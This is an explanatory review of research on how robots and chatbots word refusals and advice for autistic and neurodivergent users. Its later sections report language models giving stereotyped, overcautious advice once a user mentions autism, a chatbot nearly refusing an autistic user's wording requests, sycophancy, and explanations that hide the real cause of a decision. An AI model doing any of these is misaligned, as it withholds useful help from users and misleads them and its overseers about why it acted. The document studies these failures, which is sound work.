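The participants found the rebuke much too harsh for the hint. The data were about 89,000 times more probable if the harshness was wrong than if it was right, a ratio called the Bayes factor. They also tended to find the question too mild for the wallet, but the evidence was weak, with a Bayes factor of only 2.7. Pepper became clearly less likeable only when it rebuked someone for wanting a hint. Jackson and colleagues conclude that a robot in doubt should choose the milder response.

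The soft reply in the experiment was also the indirect one. "Are you sure that you should be asking me?" is phrased as a question but meant as a reprimand. A listener who takes words literally could answer "Yes, I'm sure" and expect Pepper to open the wallet. The experiment can't show whether people liked the reply because it was soft or because it was indirect, and the difference matters a great deal for such a listener.

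### Gentle without hinting

The experiment by Mott and colleagues separates the two qualities better. Thirty-one people from an American engineering university each played a worker called Riley, whose teammate Sam has left the room. Riley asks a robot to hand over the code Sam needs to collect his pay, take five minutes off the team's recorded time, agree that Sam is unqualified, or pretend not to recognise Sam when he returns. The robot had four replies, one for each main strategy in politeness theory, and every participant heard all 16 combinations of request and reply.

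*We Don't Ask Such Things* (Mott, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports a replication with 200 people online, nearly all in North America. They watched videos instead of speaking to the robot, and each saw only four combinations of request and reply, with every request and every reply appearing once. Participants in both studies used seven-point scales to rate how wrong the request was and how harsh, proportionate, appropriate, effective and natural the reply was. The table gives average ratings from the 2024 experiment first and the replication second. Higher numbers mean participants rated the reply as harsher, more effective or more appropriate.

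| Reply | Harsh | Effective | Appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat no: "No, that is absolutely wrong. Your request is unacceptable." | 4.95 / 3.83 | 5.32 / 5.17 | 5.11 / 5.76 |
| Chummy: "Hey friend", then "aren't you trying to get us written up today?" | 3.27 / 3.18 | 4.12 / 4.63 | 4.62 / 5.24 |
| Formal: an apology, then "on this team, we don't ask such things" | 2.19 / 2.25 | 5.00 / 5.13 | 5.85 / 6.14 |
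| Vague: "I'm surprised you asked that! What a thing to say." | 2.93 / 3.13 | 3.65 / 4.05 | 4.62 / 5.14 |

The formal reply did best overall. Participants found it the least harsh and most appropriate, and about as effective as the flat no. So a refusal can be gentle without being a hint, which matters for autistic users because softening it need not make it harder to understand.

The replication's abstract goes further and reports that people perceived indirect wording as "uncanny, irritating, or conflicting with other norms". This claim rests on answers to an open question about what else participants would want to know in a real workplace, and only five of the 200 mentioned the robot's choice of words. One published comment is still useful: "How is the team member supposed to know whether that's a yes or no?" But the ratings give no sign that the indirect replies seemed uncanny. Average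 naturalness ranged from 4.58 to 4.91 across the four replies, and the data were about four times more probable if wording had no effect on naturalness than if it did. Participants also rated both indirect replies above the midpoint for appropriateness.

Each strategy had only one or two sentences, and the chummy reply was sarcastic as well as indirect, so people may have disliked the sarcasm. A kind hint, such as "I expect Sam would like to collect his own pay", might have done better with these participants, but it would still be a poor choice for someone who misses hints.

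The results on matching are also more favourable to Jackson's idea than they look. In both experiments, the reply had the same effect on proportionality ratings whatever the request, and Mott and colleagues count this against the hypothesis that harsher replies suit worse requests. But the scale ran from "far more polite" than the request deserved to "far more harsh", with 4 as about right, so a worse request can lower every rating by the same amount and a harsh reply will still suit a bad request best. Jackson and colleagues found the same pattern in their harshness ratings and took it as support. If the effects of the request and the reply add up, the averages in the replication put the flat no at about 3.2 for Sam's pay code, a little too polite, and about 4.3 for the prank, slightly too harsh.

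Both Mott papers recommend a compromise called "bounded proportionality", in which the robot uses the flat no for requests with material consequences, the formal reply for social slights, and never the other two replies. Ruling those out seems sensible. The case for switching between the flat no and the formal reply is weaker. In the replication, the formal reply was more appropriate overall and no less effective, and there was no clear sign that this depended on the request.

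### Children who watch a robot refuse

Maj and colleagues studied what children do after seeing a robot refuse a request. They showed Pepper, introduced as Ada or Adam, to groups of children at a technology centre in Warsaw, and had usable data from 185 of them. A researcher asked the robot to imitate a cat. It agreed for some groups, but for others it replied, "No, I won't show a cat! But I can show a dog", and imitated a dog. Each child then used a tablet to choose how to ask the robot for another animal. The options included polite requests such as "Please show…" and commands such as "You must show…".

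Most children were polite in both cases, but 33% chose a command after the robot refused, compared with 17.2% after it obeyed (p = .024). They may have been copying the robot's manner, or they may have concluded that it needed firmer instructions. The evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests, because all the children in a room saw the same demonstration and the analysis treats each child as independent. Children also chose commands more often for Ada (34.9%) than for Adam (16.3%).

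A refusal seems to make a robot look more like a person. On a 25-question test about the robot's mental states, children who saw it refuse answered yes to 18.0 questions on average, compared with 16.3 for the other children. The difference was clearest for intentions and desires, probably because the robot refused to imitate a cat and offered a dog instead without giving a reason, which looks like a preference. If it had said "I have no cat sounds, but I can do a dog" (supposing that were true), the children would have had less reason to think it had a will of its own.

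Maj's team later studied 251 children aged 7 to 12, according to Science in Poland's *Children treat robots politely regardless of communicative style, Polish researchers find*. The robot refused to let the experimenter take a photo, politely in some groups and in a commanding tone in others. Between 70% and 80% of the children addressed it politely whatever its tone. This is compatible with the first study's result, because the robot in that study either refused or obeyed, while in the second it always refused and only its tone varied. Children may therefore react to a refusal without copying its tone. That is mildly reassuring for designers who want a robot to be firm with children, although the children spent only a few minutes with the robot, which is weak evidence of how they would respond over months.

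### What carries over

Only the trial of Kaspar's touch sensors set out to include neurodivergent people. Jackson, Mott, Maj and their colleagues don't report asking participants about autism, ADHD, intellectual disability or dementia. A sample of 200 adults probably included some neurodivergent people, but nobody can identify their answers. The adult studies measured what people thought of a refusal, but not whether they understood it.

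This matters most for the formal reply, which Mott and colleagues class as direct even though it never states that the robot won't do what Riley wants. "On this team, we don't ask such things" works much like the hint about sick notes, and it is literally false because Riley has just asked. The flat no includes the word "no" but gives no reason beyond condemnation. Nobody has tested "No, I'm sorry, I won't change the time, because that would be cheating", but for an autistic listener it would probably be better than either. It keeps the apology that participants liked and leaves nothing to infer.

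Matching the force of a refusal to the seriousness of the request works badly for people who may not know they are doing anything wrong. One participant in the replication thought a harsher reply would be fair if Riley had a history of improper requests. Suppose a care-home resident with dementia asks a robot, for the third time that morning, to bring her someone else's handbag. Taking it would be theft, and she has asked before, so both rules would favour a rebuke. But she thinks the bag is hers and doesn't remember the first two refusals.

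Briggs and colleagues have a better rule for her case, borrowed from a psychological theory of blame under which people deserve blame for breaking a norm if they did it intentionally, or if they had both the duty and the capacity to avoid it. The resident meets neither condition. The robot should still refuse, because the bag belongs to someone else, but it has no reason to sound sterner the third time. It could give the same answer each time: "I won't bring that bag, because it is Mary's. Yours is on your chair."

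## What autistic people ask of chatbots

The robot experiments on refusals did not establish what an autistic listener would want to hear. Several teams have since studied autistic people's views on chatbots, either by having them try one or by reading their online posts.

In *It's the only thing I can trust* (2024), Jang, Moharana and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University had 11 autistic adults ask two chatbots, Paprika and Pepper, their own questions about communicating at work. Paprika ran on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model and now several generations old. A graduate student typed Pepper's replies. The researchers presented both as automated so that participants could criticise them freely, and revealed the truth afterwards. Participants alternated between the two in conversations of up to ten minutes and rated each one.

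All 11 said that they struggled with ambiguity at work and that colleagues judged them for asking for more detail. Five felt they had nobody to ask for advice about it. One woman had stopped asking her husband because his reactions were "pretty hurtful".

Nine of the 11 preferred Paprika. They rated its helpfulness at 5.75 out of 7 on average, against 4.2 for Pepper, and felt it understood them better. Even if the 11 had been a random sample of autistic workers, the true share who would prefer Paprika could be anywhere from about half to nearly all. They weren't a random sample, since nine were women and most had degrees. Only one person played Pepper, so a more experienced adviser might have done better.

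### Why they preferred the machine

The most popular feature was Paprika's use of numbered or bulleted lists to organise its advice, which nine participants liked. Some also mentioned privacy, constant availability and low cost. Those are reasons to ask a chatbot instead of a colleague, but they can't explain why people preferred Paprika to Pepper, because participants thought both were machines.

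Speed is harder to interpret. With the first six participants, Paprika replied in 165 seconds on average and Pepper in 189. For the other five, the researchers slowed Paprika down and kept its replies to about the length of Pepper's. Paprika's lead in helpfulness ratings grew from 1.0 to 2.2 points, mainly because Pepper's rating fell. Four of those five participants still praised Paprika's speed, probably meaning that it answered the question in its first reply. Pepper often asked for more information, which put off seven participants. Paprika guessed missing details instead, which made four participants less confident that its advice applied to them.

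Andrew Begel, who led the research, gives a similar explanation in Carnegie Mellon University's *People with Autism Turn to ChatGPT for Advice on Workplace Issues*. He says Paprika's advice was no better than Pepper's, but participants wanted answers that were quick and easy to digest.

### The job coach's objections

The researchers also showed the conversations to a counsellor and job coach who prepares neurodivergent people for work. She thought much of Paprika's advice was like her own. When it suggested keeping written records of a conflict with a supervisor, she called the reply "perfect".

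But the coach thought some of the advice assumed a neurotypical reader. "Be approachable" doesn't tell an autistic person what to do, and the usual ways of doing it, such as making eye contact, may be hard for them. Paprika also tended to assume that difficult conversations would go well. It helped a participant ask a supervisor for accommodations without preparing them for a refusal. It told a veterinary assistant to make the patient's satisfaction her top priority, which could push her to overexert herself for her employer. It encouraged people to embrace their unique qualities at work, although the coach knew many autistic people had got into trouble for doing so.

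She had no reservations about Pepper's replies. But the graduate student had consulted her before the study about how to support a neurodivergent colleague, so she was partly judging her own advice.

One participant was worried about forming connections at a conference she was about to attend, and asked how to do it. Jang and colleagues later put the same question to Paprika, then added that the person asking was autistic and found much of the advice difficult. Paprika replied with a list of ten tips both times.

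| | First reply | Reply after the user mentions autism |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting people | Smile, keep open body language and start conversations | Wear something that shows an interest, and bring a friend or colleague who can make introductions |
| Choosing events | Go to networking events and join group discussions | Choose smaller sessions and take regular breaks |
| Starting to talk | Use an icebreaker | Research the speakers and prepare some questions beforehand |
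| Presenting yourself | Be yourself | Mention your autism if you feel comfortable |

The first reply's advice is somewhat contradictory, because someone who has to force a smile and join every group may not be being herself. The second is more practical, but its last tip mentions only the benefits of telling people about one's autism. Jang and colleagues call that suggestion highly questionable because of the risks of disclosure at work. The second reply is also more cautious, which fits what *Disclosing autism to AI chatbots prompts overly cautious, stereotypical advice* (Petrova, 2026) reports about users who mention a diagnosis.

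Paprika didn't ask in either reply what kind of connection the user wanted. Someone looking for a job needs different advice from someone who wants company at lunch. One short question would have settled this, though many of the participants might have found even that annoying.

### Whose judgement to trust

Jang and colleagues see a conflict between the view that experts should help disabled people manage their difficulties and fit in, and the view that disabled people's own wishes come first. That conflict explains the coach's doubts about embracing one's unique qualities fairly well, but in most of her objections she was on the participants' side. She didn't want Paprika to take eye contact for granted, put the employer first or leave people unprepared for a refusal. Participants might well have agreed with those objections if they had heard them.

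Users' preferences are good evidence about a reply's form, because readers know best whether they find it clear, but weaker evidence about its content. The participants rated the advice within minutes and had no chance to try it. The coach has experience of what happens when autistic people follow such advice, so her warning about supervisors who refuse deserves more weight than a high rating. But she is only one expert, and the students she works with may have more trouble at work than other autistic people. Whether to mask to get on with colleagues should be the person's own decision, not hers, because it depends on how much they value acceptance and how tiring they find masking.

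A better test would have been to contact the participants a month later and ask whether they had followed the advice, whether it had worked and what problems it had caused them. In the meantime, a chatbot could give users the form they liked and most of the content the coach wanted. It could say, for example: "1. Email your manager and ask for written instructions. 2. If your manager says no, ask why and keep a note of the answer." These steps are direct and easy to follow, and they prepare the user for a refusal.

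### Four uses and their risks

*I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of uses. It analyses posts by self-identified autistic people on Reddit, X and Tumblr from January 2023 to September 2025, and sorts 239 coded excerpts into four uses and another 50 into three risks.

The most common use, at 36% of the first set, was translating between autistic and neurotypical ways of communicating. Some people pasted in messages to check for sarcasm or hidden meanings, and others had ChatGPT soften their own drafts. One user wanted to tell a colleague that they had already contacted him three times and that their end users were furious. ChatGPT produced a calm message asking him to take the lead on the problem.

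ChatGPT can spare autistic people the effort of masking, but there is a risk that it also helps them mask. One person came to rely on it for every email and described it as "the ultimate masking". Another found it refreshing not to have to mask when talking to the chatbot, since it wouldn't be offended by a blunt reply.

Planning and starting tasks made up 24% of the excerpts. Users typed in disorganised thoughts or a list of everything they had to do, and ChatGPT put them in order. Ma and colleagues worry that people could lose the ability to start tasks without help. This is their own argument, and over-reliance on planning help isn't one of the three risks they coded. The concern is reasonable, but relying on a tool isn't always harmful, and someone who has never managed to plan a week alone may have little of that ability to lose.

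Another 21% concerned autistic identity. People checked their traits against diagnostic criteria or recognised themselves in ChatGPT's literal style. One user said they found out they were autistic through ChatGPT and received a professional diagnosis a year later. But a chatbot that tends to agree may confirm whatever the user already suspects. Ma and colleagues call this "reinforcing delusional thinking", which seems too strong for the posts they quote. In one, a user warns others that ChatGPT is a bad way to diagnose autism, and in another, a user has persuaded ChatGPT to call itself "autism-adjacent". The people posting warnings can evidently tell emotional support from factual confirmation, although Ma and colleagues argue that the danger lies in autistic users' inability to do so.

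Calming down accounted for the remaining 19%. One person told ChatGPT that they were autistic and overwhelmed at a public pool, and found it helpful. The researchers don't link a separate risk to this use, but agreeableness is a problem here too, because a soothing reply can confirm a frightened person's fears. The researchers suggest that chatbots separate emotional support from fact-checking and switch to fact-checking for high-stakes subjects such as medicine.

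The third risk they coded, conflict with a user's conscience, could apply to any of the four uses. Some users objected to AI's effects on the environment or its use of other people's work, and at least one stopped using it despite finding it helpful.

These figures don't show how common each use or risk is among autistic people, because the percentages are shares of excerpts and one person can write many posts. The paper's count of 3,984 posts also overstates the evidence somewhat, because it includes posts about other people, such as a husband, that the lead researcher later removed. Ma and colleagues don't report how many posts were left. They acknowledge that they couldn't verify anyone's autism or rule out posts written by AI, and that people who don't speak or who need more support are probably missing.

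Interviews avoid some of these problems but can still miss the same people. For *Navigating Neurodivergence with AI Chatbots*, Giri, Brady and Marathe (2026) interviewed 23 neurodivergent adults recruited through university mailing lists and Reddit.

### The prompts people write

Users have also tried to fix chatbots' replies themselves. *Exploring Large Language Models Through a Neurodivergent Lens* (Carik, Ping and colleagues, 2024) is a close reading of 1,653 posts, comments and replies about autism, ADHD, social anxiety and dyslexia, found by searching 61 neurodivergent communities on Reddit. They date from November 2022 to January 2024, so they describe early versions of ChatGPT. Autistic users mostly discussed help with communication, while users with ADHD mostly discussed productivity.

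Some users complained that the replies were too neurotypical. The paper features this complaint prominently, but it appears in fewer than 2% of the entries from either the autism or the ADHD communities. Autistic users complained more often that text written by ChatGPT didn't sound like them. One autistic user often used ChatGPT to find words, but it sometimes came close to refusing, responding that certain ways of discussing autism were inappropriate and explaining how varied autistic people are. The user conceded that the restriction might be wise but found it frustrating.

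The prompts people shared were mostly practical. One turned ChatGPT into an ADHD coach that asks for the day's tasks and puts the easiest first. In another, an autistic user rewrote a popular life-coach prompt. The original told ChatGPT to keep asking detailed questions about the user's life, but questions made this person's mind go blank.

An autistic user also built a custom version of ChatGPT that makes employers' instructions more direct, by either removing hidden meanings or emphasising them. The choice matters when, for example, a manager writes, "You might want to look at this before Friday." If the chatbot removes the hint, the message becomes "You can look at this before Friday", and the user may miss a deadline. If it spells the hint out, the message becomes "Your manager probably wants this done by Friday", which is just as plain and much more useful.

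*How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* (2026) describes these workarounds as system prompts, which are instructions that come before a conversation and shape every reply. Most of the examples Carik and colleagues give look more like ordinary messages typed at the start of a chat, though the custom version of ChatGPT is close to a system prompt.

Many of these users seem to want text that is easier to get through, which need not be brief. None of these examples is simply a request for shorter replies, although people with ADHD did ask ChatGPT to summarise long documents, and a dyslexic user pointed out that they still had to read whatever it wrote. In the Carnegie Mellon study, three participants sometimes found Paprika's longer replies overwhelming, but two of them still preferred to have the detail. A system prompt for these users might read: "Answer first, in numbered steps.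 Say exactly what you mean. If you need to ask me something, ask one question at the end."

### Deliberate friction and two-way translation

Ma and colleagues propose nearly the opposite for planning. Under "beneficial friction", a chatbot would make users outline a task before it helped, so that they kept practising the skill. But many of these users turn to ChatGPT because they can't get started, and they may be stuck on the outline itself. People who disliked Pepper's questions would probably dislike this too. Imposing it on adults for their own good would also be paternalistic. A setting that users could turn on would be much easier to defend. A milder version could give the first step immediately and then ask the user to suggest the second.

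They also propose that chatbots translate in both directions. Autistic users now soften their own messages and decode everyone else's, so they do all the adapting. A chatbot could instead leave a blunt message as it is and add a note explaining that the directness reflects honesty rather than aggression. The idea builds on *NeuroBridge* (2025), which uses language models to help neurotypical people understand how autistic people express themselves. It also fits Milton's view that autistic and neurotypical people both contribute to misunderstandings.

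However, the note might reveal to a colleague that the sender is autistic. It might also be false, because autistic people are sometimes angry, as the user with the furious customers seems to have been. A safer note would describe the particular message, for example "This is a request, not a complaint", and the sender would approve it first. Ma and colleagues present both ideas as future work, so there are no results yet.

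### Objections from autistic self-advocates

Some autistic people object to chatbots more fundamentally. A4A Ontario's *Canada’s Autistic Self-advocacy Organization Opposes AI Chatbots (Agents) in Autism Therapy* (2026) is a statement by the board of the Canadian group Autistics for Autistics, published on 22 November. It describes therapy in which a child as young as three plays with an AI toy while the therapist watches on monitors in another room. The board argues, without offering evidence, that this destroys the human connections autistic children most need and serves only to save therapy centres money.

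This objection is to the absence of a human, so better wording would not answer it. The only chatbot replies A4A Ontario mentions are ones that encouraged people to kill themselves, and it doesn't believe developers can fix that problem. It doesn't discuss hints, long replies or refusals.

The group also opposes AI friendships and relationships, arguing that "people need people". The strength of that argument depends on what the chatbot replaces. A three-year-old in therapy could have had a person's attention instead, while the woman with the unhelpful husband had less to lose by asking a chatbot about work. But some of the Reddit users whom Carik and colleagues studied share the group's concern. One autistic user planned to limit their use of ChatGPT for fear of giving up real friends.

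Other objections are about how chatbots speak. In *Lived Experience Using AI as an AuDHD Adult*, Furze, an autistic person with ADHD, uses AI regularly but considers it "often a horrible technology for people like me". One reason is that language models learn from much text that is inaccurate or treats neurodivergence as a sickness. Developers could reduce this problem by changing the training text or the model's instructions, but there would still be no therapist present.

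A4A Ontario says it is the first autistic-led organisation to issue a statement against AI bots in autism therapy, so its position may not be typical. Its distrust of the people who develop such tools has some basis. According to Carnegie Mellon University, researchers who reviewed 142 papers on robots for autistic people found that 90% of the work left out autistic people's perspectives. Begel says this led to a lot of technology that autistic people didn't necessarily want.

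## How advice changes when a user says they are autistic

Paprika's advice about the conference became more practical and more cautious when the researchers told it the user was autistic. But they asked only one question, and a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) made the comparison on a much larger scale in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*. They collected about 345,000 replies from six models to dilemmas of the form "Should I do A or B?", then interviewed 11 autistic adults about the results.

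### How the audit worked

If a model tells autistic users to skip more parties, it may be treating them as introverts or reacting to something else. To tell these apart, the researchers also measured how the advice changed when users said outright that they had a stereotypical trait. The audit had six steps:

1. The researchers took 12 stereotypes from earlier studies, including that autistic people are introverted, obsessive, dangerous, unemotional and honest.
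2. They wrote a dilemma for each one. For introversion, the user feels drained after work and asks whether to decline an invitation to drinks with coworkers or join them.
3. Six models each wrote 20 variations of every dilemma, which made 120 per stereotype.
4. The researchers ran the variations with a trait added ("introverted") and with its opposite ("extroverted"), to check that the trait changed the advice.
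5. They ran them again with a statement that the user was autistic, and with no such statement.
6. They compared the two effects, to see whether the diagnosis changed the advice in the same dilemmas as the trait did.

Each model answered every variation ten times in each of the four conditions, so each figure for one model and one stereotype is based on about 1,200 replies.

The check in step four makes the results much easier to interpret, because it shows that stating a trait changed the advice significantly in 64 of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype. The models advised giving up on a hard problem 67% of the time when users called themselves unintelligent and 44% of the time when they called themselves intelligent. Mentioning autism made almost no difference (60% with it, 59% without). Since stated intelligence clearly affected the advice, mentioning autism probably didn't lead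 the models to treat users as unintelligent.

The check failed for the stereotype that autistic people are mean. Only two of the six models gave mean users different advice than kind users about whether to point out a coworker's mistake. Mentioning autism also made little difference here, but we can't conclude much from that because the dilemma didn't measure what it was supposed to.

### How far the advice moved

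Wohn and colleagues measure the effect of disclosure with a gap:

gap = |P(autism mentioned) − P(autism not mentioned)| ÷ the larger of the two

Each P is the share of replies that recommend a particular option. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, advised declining the invitation in 892 of 1,200 replies when the user mentioned autism (0.743) and in 186 of 1,200 when the user didn't (0.155). Advice to decline was therefore nearly five times as common when the user mentioned autism, and the gap is (0.743 − 0.155) ÷ 0.743 = 0.79.

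The formula gives different gaps from the same data depending on which option is counted. Claude advised joining in 308 replies with disclosure and 1,014 without, a gap of 0.70. Llama 4 Scout, a model from Meta, has a gap of 0.53 for declining but 0.74 for joining, so either model can look worse. Measuring the shift in percentage points avoids this problem. The shift was 59 points for Claude and about 45 for Llama.

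Disclosure had its most consistent effects on four stereotypes. The table shows how often, across all six models combined, the more cautious option was recommended, depending on what users said about themselves.

| Dilemma and stereotype | Cautious option | Nothing | Autistic | Has the trait | Has the opposite trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social invitation (introverted) | Decline | 35% | 74% | 55% | 19% |
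| Something new (obsessive) | Stick with a favourite | 42% | 82% | 69% | 31% |
| Romance (aromantic) | Stay home | 34% | 46% | 54% | 33% |
| Conflict (dangerous) | Let it go | 36% | 43% | 44% | 45% |

Wohn and colleagues report that disclosure changed the advice significantly in 36 of the 72 combinations, although only 35 are significant by the p-values in their appendix. These four stereotypes account for 22 of them. Disclosure moved the advice by about 40 points on invitations and new experiences, but by only 12 on romance and 7 on conflict.

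The significance tests also treat every reply as independent, even though the replies come in groups of ten that answer the same text. This hardly matters for a shift of 40 points, but it matters for small ones, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash recommending honesty in 72% of replies instead of 67%.

### Why stereotypes explain only part of the shift

The table shows that mentioning autism had a larger effect than mentioning the trait. Five of the six models were more likely to tell autistic users to decline invitations than to tell self-described introverts to do so, and the sixth was equally likely. The simplest explanation, that the models read "autistic" as "introverted" and "obsessive", therefore can't fully account for their advice. The models may have combined several traits, or associated autism with noise and exhaustion as well as shyness.

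The conflict dilemmas fit the simple explanation even less well. Three models advised users to confront the other person more often when the users said they were dangerous, while five did so less often when users said they were autistic. If the models treated autistic people as dangerous, both statements should have changed the advice in the same way, but only Claude 3.5 Haiku's advice moved significantly in the same direction in both cases. Wohn and colleagues' own check therefore doesn't support their claim that most of the models tended to pathologise autistic people as dangerous.

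In the conflict dilemmas, users who called themselves autistic, dangerous or calm got about the same advice, and it was more cautious than the advice to users who said nothing about themselves. Perhaps these models give slightly more cautious advice after any self-description. The audit did not test a neutral description, such as "I am left-handed", which would have settled this.

The researchers also conclude that stereotypes explain only part of the shift, but they rely mainly on step six, where the average correlation between the two effects ranged from 0.01 for Alibaba's Qwen 3 to 0.33 for DeepSeek V3. Some individual correlations were much higher, such as 0.60 for Gemini on obsessiveness. The researchers suggest that general risk aversion and sycophancy (telling users what they seem to want to hear) account for much of the rest. The low correlations are fairly weak evidence for this,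 because with only ten replies per variation in each condition, chance strongly affects each measurement, which pushes correlations towards zero even when the underlying relationship is strong.

Some extra caution might be good advice. Masking is tiring, so an autistic person who already feels drained after work may have more reason than most to skip drinks and go home. But the model can't infer from the diagnosis whether this person dreads the drinks or has waited months for an invitation.

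The models also had to choose A or B, so they couldn't suggest going for half an hour, as a sensible friend might. They can give that sort of answer in ordinary conversations, so their real advice probably differs less than these percentages do.

### Protective or infantilising

The 11 people interviewed were aged 22 to 65, and all had a formal autism diagnosis. The interviewer, Wohn, is also autistic and told them so. Each participant looked at three charts from the audit and three pairs of open-ended replies. Each pair had one reply written for an autistic user and one for a user who hadn't mentioned autism.

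Participants disagreed about the models' caution. One appreciated it because they didn't want to be "pushed into something that would lead to burnout". Another thought it might make them more confident in a decision they were already leaning towards. But when a model discouraged an autistic user from asking someone out, a third participant was furious and said such advice could do real harm, while a fourth thought it made some sense. A fifth participant said that this kind of advice keeps people safe but is "not helping you be you". Several felt differently about different examples.

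Some replies also encouraged masking. One participant noticed that the models praised other users for standing out but told autistic users to blend in. The paper's title comes from the same participant's reaction to a reply so cold that it seemed written for the emotionless alien in *Star Trek*.

Participants were more positive about the form of the replies. Several liked the more specific, step-by-step advice that autistic users seemed to get, though three thought it could be condescending to assume they needed extra help. The researchers chose these examples by hand, so the examples don't show that disclosing autism reliably produces clearer replies.

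The only two participants who never used chatbots were among the harshest critics, and everyone who defended the caution was a regular user. With 11 people, this could easily be a coincidence. But if people who dislike this sort of advice tend to stop asking for it, a company that surveys its current users will hear too little criticism.

Nearly all the participants said they would still mention their autism when asking for personal advice. One decided during the interview to tell ChatGPT about their autism straight afterwards. The only participant who wouldn't mention it was worried that doing so would change how the chatbot phrased things.

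The cautious advice is closer to manipulation than to paternalism. It doesn't meet the earlier definition of paternalism because it leaves the user free to go to the party, but the user can't tell just by thinking about it that one word changed the answer. Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation requires intention, however, and there is no sign that anyone intended this effect. A company that learned of such an effect and chose to keep it hidden would have a weaker claim that it was unintentional.

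### Explanations that make the advice look better

When participants first saw the charts, many assumed that the models' reasoning was biased or condescending. After reading one model's short explanation of its advice to an autistic user, they judged the advice more kindly. One participant who had expected condescension found that the explanation was about the autistic person's comfort, and said, "I jumped to a conclusion that was more negative than the reality." Participants also judged the open-ended replies, which showed more of the reasoning, more kindly than the charts.

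The explanation probably didn't show them how the model made its decision. The prompt told each model to give its decision first and its rationale second, so the model had already chosen when it wrote the reasons. The same considerations may have influenced the choice, but readers can't tell that from the text. A concern for comfort doesn't refute the charge of stereotyping either. Critics object to the assumption that autistic people need comfort more than company, and the explanation repeats that assumption in kind terms.

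Claude 3.5 Haiku told tired users to join their coworkers about 85% of the time if they didn't mention autism. Suppose it tells an equally tired user who says they are autistic, "Decline. You've had a long day, and rest will help you recover." This sounds reasonable, and tiredness probably is one cause of the advice, but the explanation omits the diagnosis, which made the difference. This is another example of causal framing, because the explanation gives a true cause instead of the one the user most needs to know about.

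Omissions like this are not unusual. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work by Turpin and colleagues in which models often justified stereotyped answers without mentioning the detail that triggered the stereotype.

The interviews are limited evidence of how persuasive such explanations are. Wohn and colleagues don't say how many participants changed their minds, and everyone saw the chart before the explanation. Part of the change may have been reasonable, because someone who expects contempt but finds consideration has learned something about how the reply would feel to read. But participants at least knew about the pattern, while an ordinary user sees only the explanation and has no reason to be suspicious.

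This is a serious problem for any company that tests explanations by asking users whether they are satisfied. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested the connection between satisfaction and judgement directly. They gave high-school graduates hard science and maths problems with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong, and asked them to judge each answer. There were 25 people in each group. Some saw only the answer, some also saw an argument for it, and some saw arguments for and against. (Two further groups saw the model's reasoning or a summary of it.)

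| What people saw | Found the explanation helpful | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | – | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Argument for | 83.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 72.4% | 67.7% | 46.9% |

People rated the one-sided argument most helpful, but accepted more wrong answers with it than with the balanced one. The differences in the last column could be due to chance, because each figure comes from only about 100 judgements. The one-sided argument also raised acceptance of right answers more than of wrong ones. But a company that picked the best-rated explanation would have picked the one that did most to make wrong answers convincing.

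*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that people seeking personal advice preferred AI that validated them unconditionally, even though such validation can worsen their judgement. In the experiment in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), by contrast, talking to a somewhat sycophantic model made people more accurate on average when there was a right answer. But the paper notes that sycophancy could do more harm where identity is involved, as it surely is when advising someone who has just mentioned being autistic.

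Satisfaction is a good test of whether an explanation is clear and respectful. To find out whether it is honest, one has to compare it with what the model does. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, propose a test based on prediction. A model answers a question and explains its answer. An observer, which in their study is another language model, then predicts how the first model will answer a slightly different question, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

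score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If observers predict 70% of answers correctly without the explanation and 79% with it, the score is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%. Scores ranged from 11% to 37% across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, so explanations usually contain some real information. But 5% to 15% of them misled every observer. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men instead of swerving into four women and gave non-intervention as its principle, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the sexes.

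The same test would work for the drinks invitation. An observer who read the explanation "You've had a long day" would expect a tired user who didn't mention autism to get the same advice, but with Claude 3.5 Haiku that prediction would usually be wrong. An explanation that passed the test might be "I'm suggesting this partly because you said you're autistic. Otherwise I'd probably have told you to go." Some users would find that less pleasant to read, but they would know what to disagree with.

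### When ignoring a disclosure is the failure

The first remedy Wohn and colleagues propose is to train models to separate the disclosure from the user's intent. A model could still tell a tired user to rest if the message sounds like a request for reassurance, but it wouldn't treat the diagnosis alone as such a request. They reject training models to ignore the word "autistic", which would easily close the gap, because a user who mentions autism presumably expects it to matter, and ignoring it would be dismissive.

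Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026), in *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, show how annoying it is when an assistant ignores a disclosure. They interviewed 12 disabled adults, five of whom had told an assistant about a physical limitation and then received advice that ignored it. One had discussed their muscular dystrophy with an assistant while planning a diet. When they later said they felt unwell, it suggested getting up and taking a walk. An assistant warned another participant, who cannot stand, not to stand up too quickly.

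The opposite failure also occurred with the participant with muscular dystrophy, who had once mentioned that caregivers prepare things for them in the morning. After that, whenever the assistant recommended a glass of water before bed, it added a reminder to have the caregivers loosen the bottle cap, even when no caregiver was there.

An assistant can rule out recommending a walk if a diagnosis means the user cannot stand, but knowing that a user is autistic isn't enough to decide whether they should go for drinks. The assistant therefore has to find out more or make its advice conditional. It could say, "If noisy evenings usually leave you exhausted the next day, you could decline and suggest lunch instead. If you'd like to know these people better, you could go for half an hour." This advice takes the disclosure into account without assuming how autism affects this person.

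Users can help by describing what they need. When Taheri and colleagues asked 12 people whether they had disclosed a disability, six first described an instruction they had given, such as asking the assistant to avoid unnecessary punctuation because they used a screen reader. Several of Wohn's participants also recommended mentioning relevant traits instead of the diagnosis. The audit suggests that mentioning traits won't always be enough, because "introverted" also changed the advice considerably. Users can also state a goal along with the difficulty, as in "I'd like to make friends at work, but loud bars exhaust me."

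### Controls, comparisons and consent

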